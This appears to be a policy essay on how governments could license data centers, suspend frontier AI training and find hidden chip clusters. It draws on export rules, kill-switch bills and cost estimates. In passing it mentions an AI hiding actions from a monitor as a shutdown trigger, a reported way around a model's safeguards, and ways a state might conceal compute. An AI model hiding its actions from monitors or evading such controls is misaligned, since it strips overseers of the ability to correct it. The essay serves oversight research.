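
### The Fable 5 order and the Texas grid pause

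Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on a Tuesday in June 2026 and took it offline by that Friday. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had sent the company a private "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs an export license for a particular item. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the letter was apparently prompted by a way around the model's safeguards that Amazon's chief executive had phoned the administration about. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed there, said the letter barred foreigners from using the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic would have had to verify every user's identity, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

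One agency can therefore take a model off the market within a day. But this power would work poorly against training, because a developer doesn't need foreign customers to train a model. McGuire presumed that the letter also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, which might slow a training run without stopping it. The letter was also private, and McGuire could only guess how it covered access over the internet. Another government trying to verify a halt would want to read the order.

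Texas instead paused grid approvals for data centers. This limits how much computing developers will have in a year or two, but they can keep training at sites that already have power. They can also generate electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

An earlier Texas law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, comes closer to a suspension power. It requires new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment for cutting their consumption when the grid is dangerously short of power. A site with 50,000 H100s would need about 70 megawatts, including cooling, so a slightly larger new site would have to install this equipment. However, officials may use it only in a power emergency, and it doesn't distinguish a training run from other computing, such as a hospital's software.

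### Rules for sites, chips and models

The nearest thing to a data center license in current American law applies only abroad. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule of November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from certain other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for an H100 is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

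989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* relays a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 760 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. But the threshold counts only computing power that restricted customers receive, so a foreign site with 100,000 chips and no such customers doesn't need this license.

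The rule's most useful idea for a halt is that a change in how a chip is used can require new permission, even if the chip doesn't move. Suppose a data center in Norway has only European customers and then starts renting 2,000 H100s to a developer in Shanghai. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the Bureau treats this change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license. A domestic license could likewise require new permission when a data center switches from serving customers to training.

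The rule is weaker against data centers that already have such customers. They have 90 days from November 19 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it needs could keep running for years despite that threat. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift.

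The Biden administration tried approving foreign data centers in advance. Under an October 2024 rule, operators had to pass a review that could cover their customers and security, and the host government had to give assurances, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. American companies could then ship chips to approved data centers without a separate license for each order. This was closer to a cluster license than the current rule is, because the government approved the data center and its operator. The interim rule abolished this program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

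In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would instead regulate models in commercial use (Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would cover any company that sells access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so.

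The bill wouldn't cover a developer that had trained a very powerful model but hadn't yet sold it. The Secretary also has to determine that an incident "has occurred", such as an AI system causing ten deaths or hiding its actions from a monitor, so the bill wouldn't authorize a precautionary halt. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Moran now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, so the idea may well return.

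The European Union's AI Act also regulates models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The act's strictest duties presumptively apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But a halt would have to take effect before a model goes on the market, and the act largely exempts research and development at that stage.

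The closest model for a site-level clause is a British proposal, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It would let a minister order a data center to shut down in an AI emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by June 3, 2026. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords, the government resisted, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Sobel's amendment would not cover a secret training run, because the emergency has to involve AI that is already in wide or essential use. The American bill has a similar gap.

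A license could also apply to the chip itself, like the renewable chip licenses that O'Gara and colleagues describe. CNAS proposed such an "operating license" in 2024, according to the Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but countries would have to agree to put it in all advanced chips.

| Measure | Regulates | Official power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
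| US interim rule | Chips abroad, by their use | Refuse licenses and future exports | In force |
| US data center approvals of 2024 | Foreign sites and operators | Refuse or withdraw approval | Abolished |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models in commercial use | Order a shutdown after an incident | Introduced July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
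| UK amendment NC12 | Sites, and AI systems running there | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Undecided in June 2026 |
| CNAS operating license | Chips | Withhold the authorization a chip needs to run | Proposal |

### The terms a license would need

None of these measures would let officials stop a training run at an American data center as a precaution, but a license designed to allow this could include several of their elements.

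The size threshold could be close to the interim rule's. A limit of about 750 H100-equivalents would leave out university laboratories and cover any cluster that can reach 10²⁴ FLOP within about two weeks. The rule adds up "linked data centers" that share work, so an operator could not get under the threshold by splitting one cluster among three buildings. Computing capacity is a better measure of size than electricity. The British bill starts at 1 megawatt for data centers that serve other companies and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. One megawatt can run about 800 H100s, but it will support more computing with every new generation of chips, and a threshold set in megawatts also covers data centers with no AI chips.

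The license would have to name the building's owner, the chips' owner, the site's operator and every customer above the threshold. Under the interim rule, if a foreign data center won't give enough information about its customers, the exporter must presume a violation. A domestic license could similarly treat missing customer records as a breach.

Officials would need access before any suspension as well as during one. The Kill Switch Act provides for audits and on-site inspection after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order. By then, inspectors who had never visited might not know which machines had been used for training before the order. Regular access to power, network and billing records would let them compare activity before and after it.

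The shutdown procedure also needs testing. Sobel's amendment would require data centers to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. During an exercise, the operator could stop a real training job, save the weights and restart the job. One of OpenAI's internal rules is also worth copying. When an AI monitor flags that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios.

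The grounds for suspension matter most in court. If the only ground is danger at the site, the operator can argue that its own training run is safe, and it may be right. Officials would avoid this argument if the license separately allowed suspension whenever a lawful halt is in force. They would then have to show only that the halt exists and covers the work.

### A model clause and a test case

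A short suspension clause could read:

The license would need to let the authority suspend training at a data center if a lawful halt is in force, if the licensee has seriously breached the license, or if training there poses an imminent risk of large-scale harm. The order would have to state the ground and the reasons. The licensee would then have six hours to save the weights, stop all training and experiments on AI models, and admit inspectors, and it could not continue the stopped work elsewhere. It could keep running models that outside customers were using before the order, on chips it declares to the authority. The order would lapse after 60 days unless the authority renewed it in writing with current reasons. The licensee could appeal at once but would have to comply unless a court suspended the order. If the order was unlawful, the authority would have to pay the fixed costs of the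 idle chips.

Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 H100s at one site. A developer rents 30,000 of them to train a new model, and the other 20,000 run a chatbot and a hospital's note-taking software. The company then receives an order under a national halt on AI development.

By six o'clock the 30,000 chips have stopped training, and the hospital has seen no disruption. In those six hours the chips could have performed at most about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed MIRI assumes, so the delay does little harm. But paragraph 2 binds only the cloud company not to continue the work elsewhere. The developer, who owns the weights, could copy them to a site in Texas and restart the run there. The license should therefore require the cloud company to put the suspension terms in its rental contracts, and the authority should send the order to every licensed site at once. The contract terms would also make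 it harder for the developer to sue the cloud company for cutting it off.

The 20,000 chips that keep running are a bigger problem. If the developer secretly rented all of them for training, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, just before the order lapsed:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

Inspectors would notice if the chatbot stopped responding, but diverting only some of its chips to training would be harder to detect. Part of post-training is especially easy to hide among ordinary services because it has the model produce huge numbers of practice answers, which uses the chips much as serving customers does. These answers stay inside the building, however, so the traffic checks and slower connections described earlier would help.

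Paragraph 2 is too strict in forbidding even slight retraining. The developer may need to retrain the chatbot slightly if somebody discovers that users can get it to help with a cyberattack. A better draft would let the authority approve small updates of this kind within a day or two. An alternative, from the Kill Switch Act, is to move services to an earlier version of the system.

Compensation would be affordable if it covered only fixed costs. At $5,000 per chip per year, 30,000 idle chips would cost about $25 million over 60 days, plus the building and staff. The developer's lost profits could be many times higher, and officials might hesitate to use the clause if the government had to pay them. But if the government paid nothing for an unlawful order, suspension would be too tempting as a way to punish a company the president disliked.

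The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit and provides no compensation. Its penalty for disobeying an emergency order, up to $20 million a day, may also be too low. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for instance, comes to as much as $41 million a day. A company with a contract that large might lose more by leaving its chips idle than by paying the fine, so a license should also let officials cut the data center's power.

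### Legal weak points in the United States

A company's lawyers would first ask whether Congress had authorized the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Since 2022 the Court has also required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance, and an order to stop frontier training would almost certainly raise such a question.

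The interim rule is already open to this challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Bureau later supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. The bill hasn't become law, but the Bureau now claims much of that power without it. A license alone would not solve this problem. An operator's consent cannot give an agency authority that Congress withheld, so the suspension power has to be in a statute.

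Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away a license that a business depends on, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface mine immediately, partly because the mine's owner could get a prompt review. The Kill Switch Act has a similar design. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

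Federal law normally gives a license holder written notice and a chance to correct violations before a suspension. It makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action. A statute for AI clusters should state explicitly that a halt falls under the second exception.

Companies also have a right to know the rules in advance, and the interim rule looks vulnerable on this point. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the Bureau now maintains its restrictions have covered remote computing for Chinese companies since 2023, although the earlier rule didn't expressly say so. An operator punished for contracts signed in 2024 would have a good argument that it had no notice they were illegal.

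The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and owners of chips idled by a suspension would probably claim it. Past rulings favor the government. In 1942 it ordered gold mines to close so that their workers could move to more useful mines, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that it owed the owners no compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But an AI chip, unlike land, may lose most of its market value within four years, so a long halt would give chip owners a considerably stronger claim than the landowners had.

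An injunction could do the most damage to a halt. A judge can block an order before deciding whether it is lawful, if the company seems likely to win and would suffer harm that money can't repair. Judges also weigh the public interest and often defer to the government on national security. Even so, if a court blocked the order for 39 days, the 30,000 chips in Ohio would have time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company gets no automatic pause while the Secretary reconsiders, but a court could still grant one. Congress could require the court to decide within a week or two. It probably couldn't bar judicial review entirely, and a halt that no judge could review would deserve the accusations of authoritarianism that critics make against Plan A.

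### Why advance consent helps

An operator that has accepted a suspension clause has a weaker claim to compensation for a shutdown. Courts decide such claims partly by considering what the owner expected, and the operator cannot easily say that it expected to use its chips without interruption. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected part of a claim by the chemical company Monsanto on similar grounds, because Monsanto had given the government trade secrets to register pesticides, knowing how the law allowed officials to use them.

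The clause also narrows the legal dispute, because a judge would mostly have to decide whether a halt was in force and whether the operator had obeyed it. After an emergency order, by contrast, a judge may have to decide within days, based on conflicting expert testimony, whether AI has become too dangerous.

Nuclear regulation is a working example. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The Commission had inspectors, records and an accepted right to stop the reactors before the dispute began.

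A company's consent to a license condition does not always make the condition lawful, especially if the alternative is closing the business. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit the government can grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. It has also ruled that conditions on building permits must relate to the harm the permitted project might cause and be roughly proportionate to it. A clause that suspends training during a halt should pass this test, but one that lets officials copy every customer's data might not. Inspection requirements are easier to defend, because the Court said in 2021 that the government may require access for inspectors as a condition of certain permits.

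The argument from consent is strongest for clusters that don't exist yet, because an investor who dislikes the clause can decline to build. An operator who bought 50,000 chips in 2025 did not have that choice. Congress could give existing operators longer than the interim rule's 90 days, or offer them something in return. The 2024 scheme gave approved data centers easier access to American chips, and a domestic version could offer faster grid connections, which developers in Texas might now value highly.

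## What registries and licenses cost in ordinary times

Nobody would use the suspension clause in most years, and perhaps nobody ever would. Owners would still have to report their chips, admit inspectors and wait for permits, and taxpayers would have to pay the inspectors. Reporting and inspections at the largest sites would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips. Delays, stricter security and rules that cover small owners could cost far more.

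### Two official estimates from 2024

The Commerce Department has estimated the cost of listing large clusters and checking who rents them, both of which a registry would need.

The list comes from a rule that the department proposed in September 2024 to carry out Executive Order 14110. A company that exceeded the order's thresholds for clusters or training runs, or planned to, would have sent a notice every quarter and then answered the department's questions within 30 days. According to the proposal (Federal Register 2024), between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The department valued a lawyer's time that year at $157 an hour including overhead. At that rate, the reports would cost $785,000 a year, or about $52,000 per company if there were 15.

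The department's January 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It used 25 for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, which includes companies that resell cloud services. That difference accounts for a factor of 73. The remaining factor of about nine comes from assumptions about the work, such as whether a company updates its procedures once or three times a year. The estimated cost per company is about $11,000 to $93,000 a year.

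The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, expected the broad definition of a cloud company to cover smaller businesses. The department considered exempting them but decided that malicious customers could then use a small provider. A chip registry would have the same problem. Exempting small owners is the easiest way to save money, but cheaters could then use those owners to avoid the registry.

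Both estimates are forecasts by an agency that wanted the rules, and at least one of its calculations looks wrong. The January proposal estimates the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications that two employees would each review for ten hours at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to about $1.02 million.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act also leaves out a lot of the possible cost. CBO expects the bill's new mandates to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a burden as large. But that estimate covers only companies that must supply information and don't need an export license. Exporters that do need one might have to pay for location checks or audits, which CBO leaves out because it doesn't count license conditions as mandates. A data center owner in Ohio doesn't need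 an export license, so an estimate for a domestic registry would probably have to include the cost of checks and audits.

### Inspectors and agency staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security would be the obvious agency to run a registry, but it already has more work than it can do. Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and more leads than it could follow. He thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though officials asking for money tend to say such things. The bureau has also been slow to grow overseas, where a registry would need it most. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. A year later it had 25.

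The number of people a registry needs depends on what they have to check. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election, argued that registering new chips would take little effort because two or three American companies sell nearly all of the high-end ones. Tracking the chips after they are sold is much harder. Convergence Analysis thought the bureau might need more money even for registration.

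Recent budget requests give a fair idea of what each inspector would cost:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $106 million for 226 positions, mostly for enforcement, or $469,000 each.
- The next year's request included $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 overseas officers, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, or about $460,000 each.

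For comparison, CBO assumes $240,000 for an employee who writes regulations and processes licenses. At $450,000 each, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's scheme would cost $104 million a year, almost as much as the bureau's whole enforcement unit costs now.

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) notes that the administration wants to raise the bureau's total budget from $235 million to $450 million, but that Congress will decide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines. A registry couldn't count on that return, because inspections that find every chip where it should be produce no fines. Large fines come from a few big cases, such as the bureau's $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip equipment.

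### Delay and security at large sites

Mondaq also notes that the budget request does nothing about the bureau's backlog of export licenses. If the same bureau issued cluster licenses, finished data centers might have to wait for permission to open.

Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a site, its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, and the license arrives a month late:

$10 billion × 10% ÷ 12 ≈ $83 million

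That is more than 100 times the yearly cost of all the cluster reports in the 2024 proposal. The loss is larger if the chips have already arrived, because $6 billion of chips with a useful life of four years would lose another $125 million in value during a month in storage. The company's customers would also have to wait, and under a contract like the one between Anthropic and SpaceX, a month's delay would postpone up to $1.25 billion in payments.

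At the growth rate used earlier, the world adds about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If all of these were B200s at $30,000 each, they would amount to roughly 12 million chips costing $360 billion. Total AI investment is higher because it includes buildings and power. The American share of the chips, 72 percent, would cost about $260 billion. Delaying all of the American chips by a month would cost about $2.2 billion, or 0.8 percent of their price.

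Good rules could prevent most of this. Large data centers take a year or more to build, so the company could apply when construction starts. Congress could also let a site open automatically if the bureau doesn't answer within 60 days, although an understaffed bureau would then approve some sites it had never examined.

Security could cost as much as delay. If Plan A's security rules added 2 percent to the cost of the $10 billion site, its owner would pay an extra $200 million. Some of this isn't a cost of the license, because a developer whose model cost billions would want to protect it from theft anyway. But a data center that only serves advertisements might have to buy protection it wouldn't otherwise buy.

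### Trade secrets and lost sales

The September 2024 proposal offered companies confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The bureau called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Legal protection would not prevent a hacker from stealing the data or a departing employee from taking it to a competitor.

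The harm from a leak would depend on what officials collect. Competitors would learn little from a list of large sites, since the press already reports on many of them. But the 2024 notices would also have covered plans for the next six months, and officials would have asked in follow-up questions how each developer protected its weights. A competitor could use the plans to time its own release, and the answers about security would be very useful to a thief. Inspectors who rerun a company's work would see even more. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a leak that cost companies $1 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, many times the cost of the reports. A registry limited to owners, addresses and chip counts would avoid most of this risk.

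Chipmakers bear the cost of lost sales. Given the choice, some foreign buyers will pick a Chinese chip that doesn't report its location over an American one that does. By the estimate above, foreign buyers spend about $100 billion a year on AI chips. Most of that probably goes to American companies, which would lose up to $1 billion in revenue for every 1 percent of this market they gave up. Some lost sales would be intended, because a buyer who refuses any check may be planning to resell the chips to China. Convergence Analysis also expected American allies to object if the US government demanded reports on resales between foreign companies.

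Chipmakers would lose fewer sales under a domestic registry, since it would apply to all chips in the country, whoever made them. Cloud companies could still escape it by building abroad. Few would do so to avoid $93,000 of paperwork, but some might if they faced several months of delay.

### Large sites only, or every cluster above 16 chips

Two designs for the United States show how much the threshold affects the cost. One would only register and inspect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The other would also register every cluster above MIRI's limit of 16 and move those with fewer than 1,000 into larger shared sites, as the draft treaty would, but without restricting training. Both cost estimates depend on several guesses.

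If 72 percent of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, the country has 36 million. That is enough for at most 3,600 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, but many sites are far larger, so the actual number of sites is probably between 100 and 1,000. Paperwork for each site costs $11,000 to $93,000 a year, as in the rule on cloud customers. In the first design, one inspector, at $450,000 a year, covers two to ten sites.

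For the second design, suppose between 1 and 10 percent of American capacity is in clusters of 17 to 1,000 chips, averaging 100. That makes 3,600 to 36,000 clusters, each with the same paperwork costs as a large site. Moving a chip costs perhaps $2,000 to $4,000, including 5 to 10 percent of its price for transport and installation and the loss of a month's use. Owners spread this cost over four years. Each large site also has five inspectors, enough to keep one there day and night.

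| Yearly cost | Who pays | Large sites only | Everything above 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and records | Chip owners | $1–93 million | $41 million–$3.4 billion |
| Inspectors | Taxpayers | $5–225 million | $225 million–$2.3 billion |
| Moving small clusters | Their owners, unless the government pays | None | $180 million–$3.6 billion |
| Total | | $6–318 million | $0.4–9.3 billion |
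| Share of American chip spending | | 0.002–0.1% | 0.2–3.6% |

The totals leave out delay, security, leaks and lost sales, as well as the much larger loss if a government later ordered a halt by mistake.

Even the highest figure for large sites is small for the industry, and a month's delay would cost about seven times as much. The second design would cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much as the first and need between 500 and 5,000 inspectors, while the bureau's enforcement unit has 299 positions of all kinds. Even if Congress funded them, hiring and training that many inspectors would take years.

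### Why costs rise as the threshold falls

The cost of registering a cluster depends only slightly on how many chips it has. Somebody has to learn the rules, fill in the forms and show an inspector around, whether there are 24 chips or 100,000. At $11,000 per cluster, the paperwork for a million chips would cost $110,000 if they were in 10 clusters of 100,000, and $110 million if they were in 10,000 clusters of 100.

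Small owners pay more per chip. At $93,000 a year, a site with 100,000 chips pays 93 cents per chip. The university laboratory with 24 H100s would pay $458 per chip even at the low estimate of $11,000. Its true costs might be lower if it only had to list its chips on a short quarterly form, but a license with inspections and customer records would take much more work.

If the laboratory also had to move its cluster, which cost about $720,000, the move would add $48,000 to $96,000. The laboratory might also have to start paying for electricity, which many universities pay for centrally. A commercial data center would charge about $29,000 a year for power at the rates used earlier, plus rent. Existing research grants probably wouldn't cover any of this.

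Some losses are harder to price. Most researchers could use relocated chips over the internet, but a group that studies the hardware needs to open the machine. A hospital laboratory might need new permission to send patient data to another building. For a small company with 200 H100s, a month without them would waste between $83,000 and $167,000 of their value, and the company might also miss a customer's deadline. Amazon can move work between sites while inspectors set up their equipment, but a company with a single cluster can't.

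MIRI suggests that governments could buy the chips instead. At $30,000 per chip, buying the small clusters in this example would cost between $11 billion and $108 billion, though older chips would be much cheaper. A government that only wanted to prepare for a possible halt could leave small clusters where they are and register them with a simple form. It would know where to find them and save nearly all the moving costs. Or it could use a threshold of about 750 chips, like the one in the November rule on foreign data centers, which would exempt the university. Both options would leave some chips in buildings without inspectors, and the higher threshold would also leave many of those chips unregistered.

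### Would chips cost a few percent more?

Scott Alexander tentatively guessed that Plan A would raise chip prices by "a few percent?" A 3 percent increase would add $900 to the price of a $30,000 chip and $7.8 billion a year across the American market.

Registering and inspecting large sites would add far less than that, about $37 to the price of a chip even at the high estimate. But Plan A requires much more. If it delayed each new site by two months and made security 1 percent more expensive, the total would already be over 2.5 percent. The second design's paperwork, inspections and moves could add up to another 3.6 percent. So his guess is far too high for a simple registry, but reasonable for Plan A if regulators work quickly and too low if they don't.

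Alexander argues that the increase would hardly matter because the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3 percent increase in about a month. This is a good reason to think the rules wouldn't stop the AI boom, but prices would have fallen anyway, so the $7.8 billion would still be a cost. He may also underestimate the burden. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports in a footnote that Alexander expected the rules to move the chip industry from the 40th to the 75th percentile of regulatory annoyance, while a chip expert he consulted expected a jump from the 20th to the 95th.

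Chip prices may not reflect the full cost of registries and licenses, because most of the rules would apply to data centers, whose owners would pay for the guards, forms and delays. Owners might pass these costs on to people who rent computing when chips are scarce, but when chips are plentiful, Nvidia might have to lower its prices to keep selling to data centers.

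## What is lost by waiting for a crisis

A government could avoid these costs by waiting until it wanted a halt to look for the chips. This might work well enough for the largest American clusters, because the big cloud companies' billing records would lead officials to most of the biggest training runs within days. Medium-sized clusters would take longer to find, and foreign governments would have little reason to believe the search was thorough.

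### MIRI's timetable for a search

Scher and colleagues include a timetable for the search in an appendix to their draft treaty. The largest clusters come first because they can break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find. Most AI chips are in relatively few buildings, so inspectors would be watching most of the chips long before they found most of the clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | What a cluster just below this size could compute before its own deadline |
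|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | No deadline |

The last column uses the chip speed that MIRI assumes. A cluster of just under 10,000 H100s, for example, has until day 10:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 864,000 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Even if every inspector arrived on time, a cheater could complete a training run six to nine times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. That run would still be less than 2 percent of the size of today's largest, which matters a lot to anyone who thinks the limit is too strict.

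On day 1, every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them. Inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from carrying chips out, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Over the next ten days, officials would question server sellers and the technicians who build data centers, and visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity, such as aluminum smelters.

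Nobody has tested this timetable, and it depends heavily on what governments do before day 1. According to the appendix, they should already be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. They should also have prepared buildings for relocated chips, installed cameras and devices that limit data traffic, and trained staff. A government that met the first two deadlines would therefore already have something like a registry of large clusters when the halt began.

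Suppose an unprepared government needs 100 days to find chips that the timetable allows ten days to find. In that time, a cluster of just under 10,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

The first day of a halt would be difficult even with a list of addresses. Keeping an inspector day and night at each of 500 American sites would take about 2,500 people, far more than the Bureau of Industry and Security could send. The government would probably have to use police or soldiers who had never seen an AI chip.

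### How officials would find the chips

The search would begin with honest owners reporting their clusters and officials checking the reports against several years of sales records. These records would come from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers.

Sales records reveal who owns AI chips much more readily than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with subpoenas could do much better. But it would still spend the first weeks of a crisis finding the buildings, which a registry would already list.

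Satellites can find some of the missing buildings by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or very large chillers, but fits in about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioners.

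In one test, software that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure of 10,000 chips is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Electricity records are less useful for finding a cluster of 100 chips, which uses about 100 kilowatts, as much as many mid-size businesses. To find clusters that small, Scher and colleagues would use undercover chip sales, watch repair shops, and pay owners who came forward.

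The sizes in this table mostly follow their ratings for a search within one country:

| Method | Works well down to | How a government could protect its own secret site |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | 17 chips, if owners are honest | Leave the site out |
| Sales records | About 1,000 chips | Buy through front companies or smugglers |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 chips | Build underground or inside a factory |
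| Electricity records | About 10,000 chips | Falsify the records or generate power on site |
| Inspections | About 100 chips, once officials have an address | Refuse entry |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any size, but unpredictably | Choose loyal staff and threaten them |

### Secret government sites

Most of these methods work much better when the government wants to find the chips on its own territory. If it is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the world's chips, which is a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

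*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. A submarine cable could easily carry the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and the sea would remove the heat. At a depth of 35 meters in open coastal water, the warming at the surface would usually be too small for satellites to distinguish from natural variation. Microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the cluster, and the hum of its transformers would resemble that of a wind farm or a ship.

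Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians couldn't walk over to replace a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

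The findings on timing are more useful for deciding when to prepare. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track them, so other countries would have a good chance of noticing the construction. If they started looking after the work was finished, the repair ships might be their only evidence. A site in an old mine would be easier to detect once it was running, but a country that started watching during a crisis would have missed its construction too.

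Governments also have little reason to hide data centers today, because no agreement restricts them. Secrecy makes a site slower and more expensive to build, and companies like to publicize their largest projects. Once governments expect a halt, some will have a reason to build in secret. A record made before then would include the sites built openly, and a government could not easily deny later that those sites exist. MIRI's draft recommends that countries with large AI industries start sharing the locations of their big data centers now.

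Whistleblowers could reveal a secret site without years of preparation, because building and running one takes many people. The draft would offer them asylum. A 1992 American law set a precedent by providing up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. But nobody can count on having a whistleblower in the right place, and some governments would punish the person's family.

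### Monitoring equipment and trust between governments

Even at a known site, inspectors need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to develop and spread, in line with the estimates MIRI uses. The report lists rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere it gives the time as "a few years". It lists an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in computing as only a "maybe" after the same five years.

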